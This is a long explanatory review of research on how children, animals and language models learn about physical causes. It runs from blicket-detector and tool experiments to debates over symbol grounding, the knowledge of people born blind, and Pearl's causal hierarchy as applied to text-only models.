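In *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models* (Kosoy, Liu and colleagues, 2022), 85 children aged four and five experimented freely with an on-screen detector and three objects, two of which were blickets. For some children, either blicket alone activated the detector, while for others it took both. Half of the children had first seen clear examples of both kinds of detector, and the rest had seen ambiguous examples.

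The children set off the machine within 12 to 24 seconds on average but carried on for another two or three minutes, so they wanted more than to make it light up. Of those who had seen the clear examples, 71% produced enough evidence to identify the blickets, compared with 32% of the others. The children were better than chance at naming the blickets but far from perfect.

Kosoy and colleagues compared the children with programs that chose the most informative tests. With three objects, there are eleven possible arrangements: seven in which one blicket is enough and four in which the machine needs two. The programs needed about four tests to find the right arrangement, while children ran between 9 and 15 on average. However, the programs considered only those eleven arrangements. About two-thirds of the children put the same objects on in different orders, and some seemed to be checking whether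 the machine was reliable. These tests were unnecessary in this experiment, but they would be useful with a real machine that nobody had explained.

### Whose actions a learner can learn from

The children in the early blicket studies learned by watching, while those in Kosoy's study learned by doing. Woodward (2007), in *Interventionist Theories of Causation in Psychological Perspective*, treats this as a difference between grades of causal understanding. A learner with an *egocentric* view knows what follows from its own actions, like a rat that presses a lever for food. With an *agent* view, it also recognises that the same result would follow if somebody else pressed the lever. With a *fully causal* view, it recognises the same relationship in events that nobody brought about. Such a learner could see the wind shake fruit from a tree and realise that shaking the branch by hand would work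 too.

Toddlers seem to find this last step difficult. Two-year-olds watched a block slide into a base by itself and a toy plane then begin to spin. They learned to look towards the plane in expectation, but when they had the chance, they did not push the block into the base to make the plane spin, whereas children of nearly four did. Two-year-olds also succeeded if a person had moved the block, or if the experimenter had described the events in causal language. *Empirical Results concerning Causal Reasoning and Their Philosophical Significance*, which presents Woodward's later work, describes a stage at which children, like adults, combine what they learn from agents with what they learn from other events.

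Acting for oneself helps rule out other causes. A child who decides to put B on the machine knows that A didn't cause B to be there, so A is less likely to be the hidden explanation for what happens next. But other people's actions can provide the same evidence. The two-year-olds' success after hearing a few causal words also suggests that language can help a learner turn a prediction into an action, at least if the learner can already see and handle the objects.

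### Chimpanzees and the trap-tube

The psychologist Daniel Povinelli raised the best-known doubts about whether animals understand causes. He tested seven captive chimpanzees over several years and published the results in *Folk Physics for Apes* (2000). One of his tests was the trap-tube, which other researchers had designed for capuchin monkeys. Food lies inside a clear horizontal tube, and the animal pushes it out with a stick. A hole in the bottom of the tube leads to a trap, so the food is lost if the animal pushes from the wrong end.

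One chimpanzee, Megan, learned to avoid the trap. Povinelli then turned the tube over, so the trap was on top and could not catch anything. Megan still avoided it. He concluded that she had learned a rule about which end to push from and did not understand that food falls into holes.

But an animal loses nothing by avoiding a harmless trap. When Silva, Page and Silva (2005) gave adult humans a similar problem, they often avoided the harmless trap too. Mulcahy and Call (2006) suspected that apes also found it awkward to push food away, so they let ten apes rake it towards themselves instead. Two orangutans and one chimpanzee avoided the trap only when it could catch the food. The same three animals failed the original version, in which they had to push. So some apes have relevant knowledge, but they can use it only under favourable conditions.

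Povinelli also let his chimpanzees choose between a rake with a solid head and one with a head too floppy to move food. As a group, they chose no better than chance. The main objection concerns their upbringing, because Furlong, Boose and Boysen (2008) found that chimpanzees raised in close contact with people did better with such rakes.

Penn and Povinelli (2007) reviewed the wider evidence and found no convincing case of an animal reasoning about causes it cannot perceive, such as weight or force. They accepted that animals do more than form associations, but argued that only humans reinterpret what they see in terms of such hidden causes. Their conclusion rests on a lack of evidence, so it depends on whether the tests were fair to the animals.

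### Rats, apes, monkeys and crows

Blaisdell and colleagues (2006) tested whether rats treat an event they cause differently from one they only observe. The rats learned that a light was followed by a tone and, on other occasions, by food. A rat that hears the tone therefore has reason to suspect that the light came on and that food is available, unless it produced the tone itself by pressing a lever. The rats searched for food less after producing the tone than after just hearing it, as if they knew that their own action had caused the tone.

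Dwyer, Starns and Honey (2009) proposed the simpler explanation that a rat busy with a lever has less opportunity to search for food. Blaisdell's team could partly answer this, because lever-pressing did not reduce searching in rats that had learned a different order of tone, then light, then food. The experiment is suggestive, but its evidence is how often rats put their noses into a feeder, which many things besides causal understanding can affect.

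Apes have done well on a version of the blicket test. Völter, Sentís and Call (2016) used a detector that released a reward. Chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans ignored an object that worked only alongside another, much as children of two and a half did. The gorillas failed the training. When the task required reconsidering earlier evidence in light of a later trial, three-year-olds could do so after watching the experimenter act, but apes succeeded only when they had acted themselves. Because the apes had food to gain, it is hard to know whether they were looking for a cause or just trying to get the food.

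*Do Capuchin Monkeys (Cebus apella) Diagnose Causal Relations* tested that point. The monkeys put objects on a detector and learned which ones activated it, as long as it gave them food. When it produced only lights and sounds, they stopped trying new objects, even though knowing which ones worked would have earned them food later. The children in Kosoy's study kept experimenting for minutes with no reward except the light. The monkeys may therefore lack the motive to investigate rather than the ability to learn, although lights and sounds may also interest monkeys less than they interest children.

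New Caledonian crows, which make their own tools, are often cited as evidence that humans are not the only animals that reason about causes. Taylor, Miller and Gray (2012) had a stick poke out of a hole in a hide near the birds' feeding place. If the crows had seen a person enter the hide before the stick moved and leave afterwards, they soon went back to feeding. If they had not seen this, they inspected the hole more warily, as though someone might still be inside. Critics replied that seeing a person leave could have calmed the birds even if they did not reason about what had moved the stick.

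In a later experiment, Taylor and colleagues (2014) showed crows and two-year-old children that a reward followed when a block moved. The children then used a new action to move the block themselves, but the crows did not. Jacobs and colleagues (2015) objected that crows had invented such actions elsewhere. In one case, crows pushed down a platform with their beaks to release food, and later dropped stones on it. But those crows had first learned about the platform by pushing it themselves, so the case doesn't show whether they could have learned the same thing by watching.

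On this evidence, human causal understanding seems especially rich, though the gap is smaller than Penn and Povinelli suggest. Apes can discount a false cause, and rats may distinguish causing from observing. People are better at learning from events they didn't cause, and they look for causes even without a food reward. Having a body and acting on the world can't be the full explanation, because this is true of apes too. Something else must contribute, whether a difference in the brain, language, teaching or some mixture.

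### Technical reasoning

Osiurak and Reynaud (2020), in *The elephant in the room*, attribute the difference to what they call technical reasoning, the ability to reason about the physical properties of objects. Someone who wants to cut a tomato starts from the general principle that something hard, thin and sharp will cut something softer, and looks for an object that fits. A separate system in the brain selects the hand movements only after the person has imagined the blade moving through the tomato. If the cut fails, they reason again and try another angle or tool. They use the same principle to choose a saw when they need to cut a board.

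Evidence from patients with brain damage suggests that people use tools by drawing on a general ability to reason about objects, rather than by recalling stored movements. An older theory held that the brain stores a movement programme for each familiar tool, such as the swing of a hammer. If so, people with damage to those programmes should still be able to work out how to use a tool they have never seen. But patients with damage to the left side of the brain who struggle with familiar tools tend to struggle with new ones too. Patients with semantic dementia, who lose their general knowledge of what things are for, can still be fairly good at using tools.

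Osiurak and Reynaud accept that chimpanzees crack nuts with stones and choose heavier stones for fresh nuts than for dry ones. But most animal tools extend or strengthen a movement, as a stick extends an arm's reach, while a knife or a pencil turns the movement into a different kind of action. Only humans harness wind, water and fire. Other researchers who favor the general account doubt that technical reasoning is unique to humans, and the ape results give that doubt some support.

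Osiurak and Reynaud argue that technical reasoning draws on knowledge that is hard to put into words, like knowing how to ride a bicycle. If they are right, people's writing about tools probably leaves out much of this knowledge.

### The wheel that improved by itself

A traditional bow is hard to design because its length, thickness, taper and string all affect each other, but generations of people may have improved it by copying whichever bows shot furthest. Maxime Derex and colleagues (2019) tested whether people could improve a tool this way without understanding how it works.

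The experiment used a wheel that rolled down a one-metre track and had four spokes, each with a weight that could slide in or out. Two things determine the wheel's speed. Weights close to the hub make it easier to spin, and an off-centre weight in the right starting position gives it an early push. French students worked in 14 chains of five. Each student had five attempts to make the wheel faster, and received the settings and speeds of the previous person's last two attempts. Afterwards they took a ten-question test, judging which of two wheels would be faster.

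The final wheels made by the first person in each chain took about 29 seconds on average. By the fifth person, the average had fallen to about 25 seconds, which closed roughly 70% of the gap to the fastest possible wheel. Scores on the test stayed at about four and a half out of ten. In 14 further chains, people could also pass on a written theory, but the wheels improved no faster. Most of the theories were incomplete or wrong. People who inherited a theory about only one of the two factors learned more about that factor and less about the other, because they tried a narrower range of wheels.

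The finding that understanding did not improve is disputed. *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel* reports that every question in the original test offered "no difference" as an answer, which was always wrong. People who expected it to be right about a third of the time would have lost marks for reasons unrelated to their understanding of the wheel. Osiurak's team rebuilt the apparatus, wrote new tests without that option, and found that understanding rose along with speed.

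Högberg, Lombard and colleagues ran a third version with 90 people in Gothenburg (*Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, 2024). Participants' scores on the test had no clear relationship to the speed of their wheels. But the written theories improved over the first four people in each chain, and better theories were associated with faster wheels. Högberg and colleagues argue that the test was flawed because people had practised building wheels and then had to compare pictures of them. They also point out that the participants chose settings on a computer and never handled the wheel.

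These replications weaken the claim that people learned nothing about the wheel, but they don't show that anyone needed to understand it fully to improve it. The original result is still good evidence that performance can improve much more than understanding does. A society's technology is therefore a poor guide to what its members understand about causes, because much of their success comes from methods they inherited. Part of that inheritance can be written down. In Derex's main experiment, each person received only two sets of positions and two speeds from the person before, then tried out wheels of their own.

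Inherited methods are hard to adapt when people don't know why they work. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* gives the example of manioc, a root that can release cyanide unless people prepare it carefully. Cooks have passed on the steps for generations without knowing what each one does. This works while conditions stay the same, but if water runs short or a new variety arrives, a cook who knows only the steps can't tell which ones are safe to change.

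## What can text carry about the physical world?

Critics of language models argue that text leaves out most of what people know about the world, much as a manioc recipe can give every step without explaining why any of them matters. Some argue that words can't connect a reader to things unless the reader has already encountered some of those things. Others argue that text contains too little physical detail. These objections need different answers, because a system could correctly predict where a glass will land without having that connection, or have the connection and still predict badly.

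### A dictionary with no way out

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad (1990) gave the standard form of the complaint that text alone doesn't connect words to the world. He imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. Every entry leads only to more unfamiliar symbols. A person who already speaks another language might eventually work out the meanings, as scholars have done with ancient scripts, because they know what sorts of things people write about. A person with no first language would never learn what any of the symbols mean. Harnad argued that a program that only manipulates symbols is in the same position.

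His example builds on the Chinese Room, a thought experiment that the philosopher John Searle published in 1980. A man who knows no Chinese follows rules for answering Chinese questions with Chinese symbols. His answers are perfect, but he doesn't understand them. Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, point out that Searle's criticism also applies to neural networks, while Harnad's applies only to programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules. Harnad hoped neural networks would be part of the solution.

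In Harnad's solution, a learner stores likenesses of what it has sensed, which lets it tell one horse from another. It also learns to detect the features that horses share and mules lack, and the word "horse" gets its meaning from this ability. Somebody who can recognise horses and stripes can then learn what a zebra is from a single sentence, and recognise one at first sight. So even on Harnad's account, many words can be learned without direct experience of what they refer to, as long as other words are grounded in such experience. A text-only model has no words grounded in this way. In *Language writ large* (2025), Harnad maintains that models such as ChatGPT completely lack this grounding in sensation and movement. He suggests that some of their apparent depth comes from constraints that human language imposes at a large scale.

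### The octopus on the cable

Two computational linguists applied the argument directly to language models. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, separate form, such as marks on a page, from meaning, which they define as a relation between expressions and what speakers intend by them. In symbols,

*M* ⊆ *E* × *I*,

where *E* is the set of expressions, *I* is the set of intentions, and *M* contains each pair (*e*, *i*) in which the expression *e* can convey the intention *i*. A text-only model sees only the *e* of each pair. Bender and Koller conclude that it can't learn which *i* belongs with it, however much text it reads.

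In their best-known illustration, two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen either island, but it learns to predict B's replies, and one day it cuts the cable and answers A itself. It handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, the octopus can still reply plausibly with "Cool idea, great job!", because B used to answer similar messages that way. Then a bear chases A, who has only a few sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus has no idea what she means and can't help.

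Bender and Koller gave the bear problem to GPT-2, a 2019 language model, which replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" Chatbots now answer such questions with sensible advice. Their developers have also trained them on images and human feedback, and Bender and Koller accept that such additions could teach some meaning. But the octopus may fail largely because it overheard only A and B, who could both see coconuts and had no reason to describe them to each other. Encyclopaedias, manuals and children's books explain things to readers who have never come across them. An octopus that learned from these might still have trouble picking a coconut out of a row of objects, though this would be a failure of recognition rather than prediction.

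In their second thought experiment, Bender and Koller imagine a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub, a website where programmers share their work. They argue that it could not work out what a program does when it runs, because code doesn't show its results. Colleagues replied that GitHub also contains unit tests, which specify what a program should return for a given input. Bender and Koller granted that a model could learn the meaning of Java from these tests, but only if its developers had equipped it to recognise and interpret them.

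Ordinary writing contains something similar. For example, "The glass rolled off the table and smashed on the tiles" describes a starting situation and its outcome. Reports of experiments describe both more carefully, and may even let readers learn causes without acting on the world themselves. So Bender and Koller's concession matters more for physical prediction than their conclusion suggests, because a model can learn that glasses smash on tiles without knowing what a speaker intends.

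### The limits of language

In *AI and the limits of language*, the philosopher Jacob Browning and Yann LeCun (2022) describe language as one of several ways to compress information, and one that loses physical detail. It is good at expressing separate objects, their properties and the relations between them. It is worse at conveying irregular shapes, moving objects, complicated mechanisms and the movements needed to surf a wave, which pictures, recordings or practised skill capture better. People can follow short and ambiguous sentences because they bring their own knowledge. For example, a reader who knows how big boxes and pens usually are will take "pen" in "the box was in the pen" to mean a playpen.

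Browning and LeCun accept that models gain some genuine understanding from predicting words, since predicting the answer to a puzzle often requires solving it. But they conclude that a system that learns only from language could never come close to human intelligence, however much more training it gets.

Some of their evidence is out of date. They wrote that models could explain long division but not do it, and could keep track of only about a paragraph. Neither is true of today's leading models, but their point about shapes and movement doesn't depend on those failures. If that point is right, text-only models should do worse on situations that are harder to put into words.

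### LeCun's arithmetic

LeCun has since turned the point about detail into a calculation, which Yang (2026) reports in a Chinese news story for the site DoNews, under a headline that translates as *Yann LeCun: AI Trained Only on Text Can Never Reach Human-Level Intelligence*. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports a talk in Paris in July 2026 at which he argued that language models are useful but will not lead to real intelligence. He has a commercial interest in that conclusion, because he left Meta, where he had run AI research, to found AMI, a company that builds world models.

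| Source of data | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Text for a large language model | 20 to 30 trillion tokens × 3 bytes | 60 to 90 terabytes |
| A child's vision up to age four | 16,000 waking hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes | about 115 terabytes |

LeCun argues that a four-year-old has taken in as much data through the eyes alone as a large model gets from almost all publicly available text, rounding both totals to about 100 terabytes. If a token is roughly a word, a person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need about 150,000 years to read that text.

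But bytes measure storage, and counting them is a poor way to measure how much there is to learn. By this count, a child who stares at a blank wall for an hour receives 7.2 gigabytes, as much as 2.4 billion tokens, or about 24,000 books of 100,000 tokens each. Ordinary vision is less repetitive, but each moment still usually looks much like the one before. Some of this repetition is useful, since seeing a ball in many successive positions shows how balls move. Even so, nobody knows how much of the 115 terabytes gives a child anything new to learn.

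Harnad noted that raw sensory images are "too unselective" for identifying things, so a learner has to find the few features that separate horses, for example, from everything else. Text, by contrast, is already selective, because someone who writes "the horse kicked over the bucket" has picked out the animal, the object and the event. But writers also leave out much of what everyone can see.

People born blind are the hardest case for the calculation, because they receive none of the 115 terabytes yet develop accurate spatial intuition through touch and movement. The calculation also gives no special role to a body, since a camera could collect as many bytes as a child's eyes, so at most it supports training AI on video.

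### Einstein's falling observer

Even if a model learned everyday physics from text, it might be unable to go beyond what people have written. Zahavy (2026) makes this argument about new scientific theories in *LLMs can't jump*. He separates three kinds of reasoning. Deduction applies a rule to a case, induction finds a rule in many cases, and abduction proposes a new idea to explain something surprising. He accepts that AI is good at deduction and induction, but argues that Einstein needed abduction to arrive at general relativity, his theory of gravity.

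Zahavy argues that neither induction nor deduction could have produced general relativity. Induction would have failed because physicists had almost no errors to learn from. Newton's laws worked extremely well, and astronomers blamed the one known anomaly, in Mercury's orbit, on an undiscovered planet. Deduction would have failed because it needs starting assumptions, and Einstein's were new.

Einstein imagined a physicist in a sealed box that accelerates through empty space. When the physicist lets go of objects, the floor rises to meet them, so they all seem to fall at the same rate whatever they are made of. Objects do the same under gravity. This led Einstein to the crucial assumption that gravity and acceleration are physically equivalent, at least within a small region.

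Zahavy calls this embodied simulation, and argues that language models can't do it because they have words for physical sensations but not the sensations. He proposes a simulated world in which an AI system can act, for instance by cutting a lift's cable, rather than only watch. He limits this proposal to the physical sciences. He also thinks a language model could plausibly derive general relativity if given Einstein's assumptions.

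Replies appeared within months. *Abduction Without a Body?* (2026) accepts that bodies helped people create scientific ideas, but argues that one can reason with those ideas without having a body. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) cites the physicist Max Planck as a counterexample. In 1900, he explained the light given off by hot objects by assuming that energy comes in fixed amounts, which doesn't match any bodily sensation. *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (2026) describes another response, which holds that the "jump" is not a single ability, so tests should separate the different ways of making it.

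Einstein's case is also weaker evidence than it seems that such a discovery requires a body. Nobody had ever stood in a box accelerating through empty space. In a passage that Zahavy quotes, Einstein says his idea gave meaning to the "experimental law" that all objects fall with the same acceleration. Experimenters had confirmed that law to about one part in a billion, far more precisely than anyone could feel. Both the law and the imagined box are easy to put into words, though this doesn't prove that a language model could have had Einstein's idea.

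### The people behind the text

The most direct reply to the complaint about detail is that writers live in the physical world and describe what happens in it. In their descriptions, glasses fall off tables, smash on tiles, sometimes survive on carpets and rarely float. Text therefore reflects patterns in the world, though indirectly and incompletely. To predict words well, a model has to learn many of these patterns. It might then combine what it has learned about plastic, rugs and heights to predict the outcome of a fall that nobody has described.

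In *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill answer the complaint about connection by arguing that a concept gets its meaning mainly from its relations to other concepts, and that a model can recover many of these relations from text. After all, people understand many words for things they have never perceived or that don't exist. On this view, a learner could get meaning from Harnad's dictionary if they could work out all the relations between its words at once.

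One objection is that the same web might fit more than one world. For example, a learner might swap left and right throughout and never find a contradiction. This is a serious problem for a theory of meaning, but less so for physical prediction, because that learner would still predict that the glass falls off the table and breaks.

Mollo and Millière argue that a model's inner state can be about coconuts if it carries information about coconuts and training gave it the function of doing so. Text connects the model to real coconuts because people who had seen them wrote about them. They think that training on human feedback can give a model's states the right kind of function, and that neither images nor a body is necessary or sufficient for this.

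These replies weaken the claim that a text-only model's words don't refer to anything. They don't show how much the model knows, because referring to something takes very little knowledge. A person can talk about a carburettor without knowing what happens when it clogs.

### What people born blind know

People who have never seen offer a partial test of how much language can teach. Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny (2019) asked people born blind and sighted people about the appearance of animals. The groups largely agreed about size, height, shape and skin texture, but disagreed about colour. Sighted people found colour the easiest feature to describe, so this result is surprising if blind people learn about appearance by remembering descriptions. The pattern suggested that blind participants had inferred what animals look like from the kind of animal and where it lives. For example,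 someone who knows that a bat is a flying mammal can infer that it has fur and is shaped rather like a bird.

In a later study, Kim, Bedny and colleagues (2021) found that blind people were less likely than sighted people to say that bananas are yellow. But both groups thought that two bananas, or two stop signs, were more likely to share a colour than two cars, and they explained colours in similar ways. Language had taught the blind participants more about why objects have their colours than about what those colours are. This is encouraging for learning from text, since general explanations, unlike memorised facts, apply to new objects.

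Text conveys fine physical detail less well than broad distinctions. Blind and sighted people agreed that elephants and rhinos are larger than bears and cows, but only sighted people judged bears to be larger than cows, according to *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations*. In *Neural specialization for 'visual' concepts emerges in the absence of vision*, blind and sighted people judged how similar words were in meaning. The two groups' answers matched closely for verbs about the mouth (a squared correlation of 0.87), but much less for birds (0.37). Blind people also agreed less with each other about birds than sighted people did. *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* also found substantial shared knowledge between blind and sighted people, with the largest differences for animals.

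Language may even pass on associations that people seldom state. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018) found in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* that people blind from an early age, like sighted people, judged red to be heavier than yellow, though less strongly.

Blind people are only a rough guide to text-only models. They can touch, hear, move and keep their balance, so they already know what size, weight and texture are when someone tells them about a bear. They also learned language from people who shared their surroundings. They might use another sense in place of sight, like the blind man in John Locke's story who compared scarlet to the sound of a trumpet. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* gives some evidence against the idea that they substitute another sense. When people compared colour words during a brain scan, the similarity of the colours was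 reflected in a visual area in sighted people, but in language-related areas in blind people. Language can therefore make up for much of one missing sense. This doesn't show whether it could make up for all of them, although models read far more words than any person hears.

### Colours, pictures and captions

In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (2021), Mostafa Abdou and colleagues compared how text-only models arrange colour words with a standard map that places colours by how alike they look to people. The arrangements matched better than chance, and more closely for warm colours than for cool ones. A model could match the map by placing orange between red and yellow without representing what orange looks like.

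*Symbols and grounding in large language models* (2023) argues that if a text-only model and one with sensory data represent concepts in the same way, there is little reason to think the sensory data made a difference to those concepts.

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh and colleagues extended the comparison to images. They gave pictures to vision models and the matching captions to language models, then compared which items each model treated as most alike. The overlap grew as the language models improved, and they proposed that different kinds of model are converging on a shared representation of reality. But the overlap reached only about 0.16 out of 1, and they left open whether this was a strong match. The result is good evidence that captions and pictures lead models to some of the same groupings, but weak evidence that text can replace pictures.

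In *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) cite a study in which language models accurately predicted brain responses to what people and monkeys saw. They ask how far sensory experience is already embedded in language, and whether researchers can separate the two.

### Which features models recover

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) made the most detailed measurements of what text leaves out, in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*. They asked four models to rate about 4,442 words and compared the results with ratings from thousands of people. Seven questions were about general features, such as how pleasant or easy to imagine something is. Six were about the senses, such as how much people experience a flower by smelling it, and five were about movements of parts of the body.

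The table gives the number of questions on which each model agreed with individual people about as well as people agreed with each other.

| Model | Trained on images? | General (of 7) | Senses (of 6) | Movement (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | No | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | No | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | Yes | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini | Yes | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The text-only models did not reach the human standard on any question about the senses or movement. GPT-4 did much better, and its advantage over GPT-3.5 was greatest on questions related to vision. An earlier version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), reported correlations with people's visual ratings of 0.27 for GPT-3.5 and 0.76 for GPT-4. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that learning from images helps.

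But images are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Gemini was trained on images but met the human standard on none of the sensory questions, while GPT-4 met it on touch and taste, although it has never touched or tasted anything. OpenAI and Google have not published enough about how they trained these models to rule out other differences. The questions are also about how people experience objects, not how objects behave. A model might misjudge how much people associate a ball with their feet and still know which way the ball will roll.

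Later work suggests that some of the low scores came from difficulty with the rating task. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) further trained GPT-4o-mini, a small model, on human ratings of about 2,400 English words. Before this, its ratings on the visual question had almost no correlation with people's (−0.08), even though it had been trained on images. On a test set of 1,572 words, the further training raised the correlation between the model's overall pattern of similarities and people's from 0.19 to 0.72. Training on Dutch ratings instead raised it to 0.58.

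The model's new training data consisted of words and numbers, so it gained no new sensory experience. It may already have had much of the information and learned how to express it as a rating, or it may have learned new associations from people's answers. Either way, written data greatly reduced a gap that had seemed to result from missing senses. However, training on questions and answers about the same kind of knowledge barely improved the model's ratings.

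A model can rate concepts much as people do without using them as people do. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) tested 21 models on abstract words such as "justice". When the task was to rate how strongly a word relates to the senses, emotions and so on, the best model's correlation with people came within about 0.1 of the correlation between people. When the task was to list whatever came to mind, no model had a correlation with people above 0.38, compared with more than 0.9 between groups of people. The models gave more word associations and fewer feelings than people did. Larger models did no better on this task, and neither training on images nor changing the instructions closed the gap.

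## Can causes be learned without acting?

A text-only model that misjudges how people experience the smell of a flower might improve with more text. But the computer scientist Judea Pearl's theory of causation gives a mathematical reason to think that more data of the same kind would never be enough to learn causes. Critics have used this reasoning to argue that a system that only reads can learn which things occur together, but not which things cause which.

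### Seeing, doing and imagining

In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), Pearl sorted questions into three levels, each of which requires information that the levels below it lack. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, match the levels to seeing, doing and imagining. With a barometer and a storm, the questions are:

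1. Seeing: the needle reads low, so how likely is a storm? The notation is *P*(storm | low), the probability of a storm among the occasions when the needle happens to read low.
2. Doing: someone pushes the needle down to low, so how likely is a storm now? This is *P*(storm | do(low)).
3. Imagining otherwise: the needle read low and a storm came, so would the storm have come if the needle had read high? This is *P*(storm<sub>high</sub> | low, storm), where the subscript marks the imagined change.

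Seeing a barometer read low and forcing it to read low can imply very different probabilities of a storm. Suppose the air pressure is low 30% of the time. A storm follows with probability 0.8 when the pressure is low and 0.1 when it isn't. The barometer reads low with probability 0.95 when the pressure is low and 0.05 when it isn't.

Over 1,000 days, the pressure is low on 300, and the barometer reads low on 285 of those. It also reads low by mistake on 35 of the other 700 days. That makes 320 low readings. Storms follow on about 228 of the 285 days and about 3.5 of the 35, so

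*P*(storm | low) = 231.5 / 320 ≈ 0.72.

Now suppose someone holds the needle down every day. The pressure is still low on only 300 days, so there are 240 storms on those days and 70 on the rest:

*P*(storm | do(low)) = 310 / 1,000 = 0.31.

Holding the needle up also gives a storm probability of 0.31, although a storm follows a naturally high reading only about 12% of the time. Low readings and storms are correlated because low pressure causes both. Intervening on the needle stops the pressure from setting its position, so the position no longer gives any information about the weather.

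The same gap can make a harmful drug look good. In an invented example from Bareinboim and colleagues, 74% of patients who take a drug survive, compared with 32% of those who don't. But doctors mostly give it to patients with high blood pressure, who also have a natural resistance to the disease. Survival would be 25% if everybody took the drug and 40% if nobody did.

Imagining what would have happened otherwise requires still more information. About 90% of the untreated patients who survived would have died if they had taken the drug, but no experiment can show this directly, because nobody can both take the drug and not take it. Similarly, someone who could set the air pressure at will and confirm the probabilities of 0.8 and 0.1 still could not say how likely it is that a particular storm under low pressure would also have come at normal pressure. The answer could be anything from 0 to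 12.5%, depending on whether the conditions that produce storms at low pressure also produce them at normal pressure.

### What observation leaves open

Someone could record the needle and the storms for decades without ever touching the barometer. The records would fit a world in which the needle controls the weather, with a low needle causing a storm 72% of the time and a high one 12% of the time. In that world, pushing the needle down would bring storms. More years of records could not rule out that world. Recording the air pressure as well would not rule out every such world, since the needle might change the pressure, which then changes the weather.

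Bareinboim and colleagues proved that this problem is general. According to their *causal hierarchy theorem*, for almost any system of causes, complete knowledge of what goes with what leaves some questions about interventions open, and complete knowledge of interventions leaves some questions about counterfactuals open. "Almost any" means that a system picked at random has zero probability of being an exception. The first of these gaps, between observing and intervening, exists in every system.

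A more powerful learner can't avoid this limit. *The Causal-Neural Connection* (Xia, 2021) showed that the theorem still holds for neural networks, even though they can approximate almost any function. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) measures how much information can be missing. For some systems, a short description of fixed length covers every answer about how the variables are associated, but the answers about interventions need a description that grows with the square of the number of variables. Ten times as many variables therefore need about a hundred times as much information. These are worst cases, and the gap may be smaller in ordinary systems.

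However, the theorem concerns data without causal assumptions, and Bareinboim and colleagues stress that it doesn't show that causes can never be learned from observation. Someone who already knows that pressure moves the needle, and not the reverse, can calculate the 0.31 from records of the pressure and the storms without touching the barometer. Much of causal inference consists of working out which assumptions are enough to answer which questions.

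Causal knowledge is not enough by itself either. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that a model with the right causes but the wrong frequencies can't reliably predict the effects of interventions. For example, a model might correctly represent how barometers work, but if it wrongly put the frequency of low pressure at 60%, it would estimate a 52% chance of a storm after someone pushed the needle.

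### Causal parrots

Language models might be able to learn what interventions do from text alone, although the theorem seems to rule this out. Under the theorem, learning about interventions requires causal assumptions, but the text itself may state them. *Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) calls this a "loop hole". To find out whether altitude affects temperature, a researcher could take measurements on many mountains and analyse them. A language model can read in an encyclopaedia that air gets colder higher up. The model observes that sentence as it does any other text, but the sentence also answers a question about an intervention.

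In another of their examples, countries that eat more chocolate have more Nobel prizewinners per head, with a correlation of 0.79, probably because wealth increases both. A reader could not learn this cause from a table of chocolate and prizes, but could learn it from a sentence saying that wealth explains both, and then work out that handing out chocolate would not produce more prizewinners.

Zečević and colleagues conjecture that a language model answers a causal question correctly only when its training text contained the fact and repeating it was the best way to reduce the model's errors in training. On this view, the model "talks" about causes like a parrot, without having a causal model. It also repeats false claims, which would explain why its answers are sometimes right and sometimes wrong.

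They say the conjecture is very hard to prove. They would have to identify what put the causal facts into the training text, show that repeating those facts minimises training error, and show that models do repeat them. They consider the first two steps close to impossible, so they tested only whether models give the right answers, mostly with systems from the time of GPT-3. Wrong answers can't settle the matter, because a model could make mistakes whether it reasons poorly about causes or poorly repeats what it has read.

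One of their own results counts against the conjecture. They told GPT-4 how invented things with names like "Quab" and "Blaong" affected each other, and it drew the right conclusion every time, although its training text is unlikely to have contained facts about them. They could reply that the question supplied the facts and that text often shows how to link one cause to the next, but applying a general rule to a new case is more than reciting what was in the training text.

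Zečević and colleagues also suggest that people use "understanding" to mean learning from measurements rather than from reading about the results. By that standard, hardly anyone understands that smoking causes cancer, because most people learned it by reading or hearing about it. A fairer way to test whether a language model only repeats causal claims is to see whether it can find the causes in a system that nobody has described.

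### Experiments in writing

Pearl has since changed his mind about part of this. He told Amstat News (2023) that the restrictions "do not hold anymore because the data is text", which may contain information about interventions and counterfactuals. In another part of the interview, quoted in the forum post *At 87, Pearl is still able to change his mind*, he said that he had needed to reconsider his proof because he had overlooked the possibility that training text would contain causal information.

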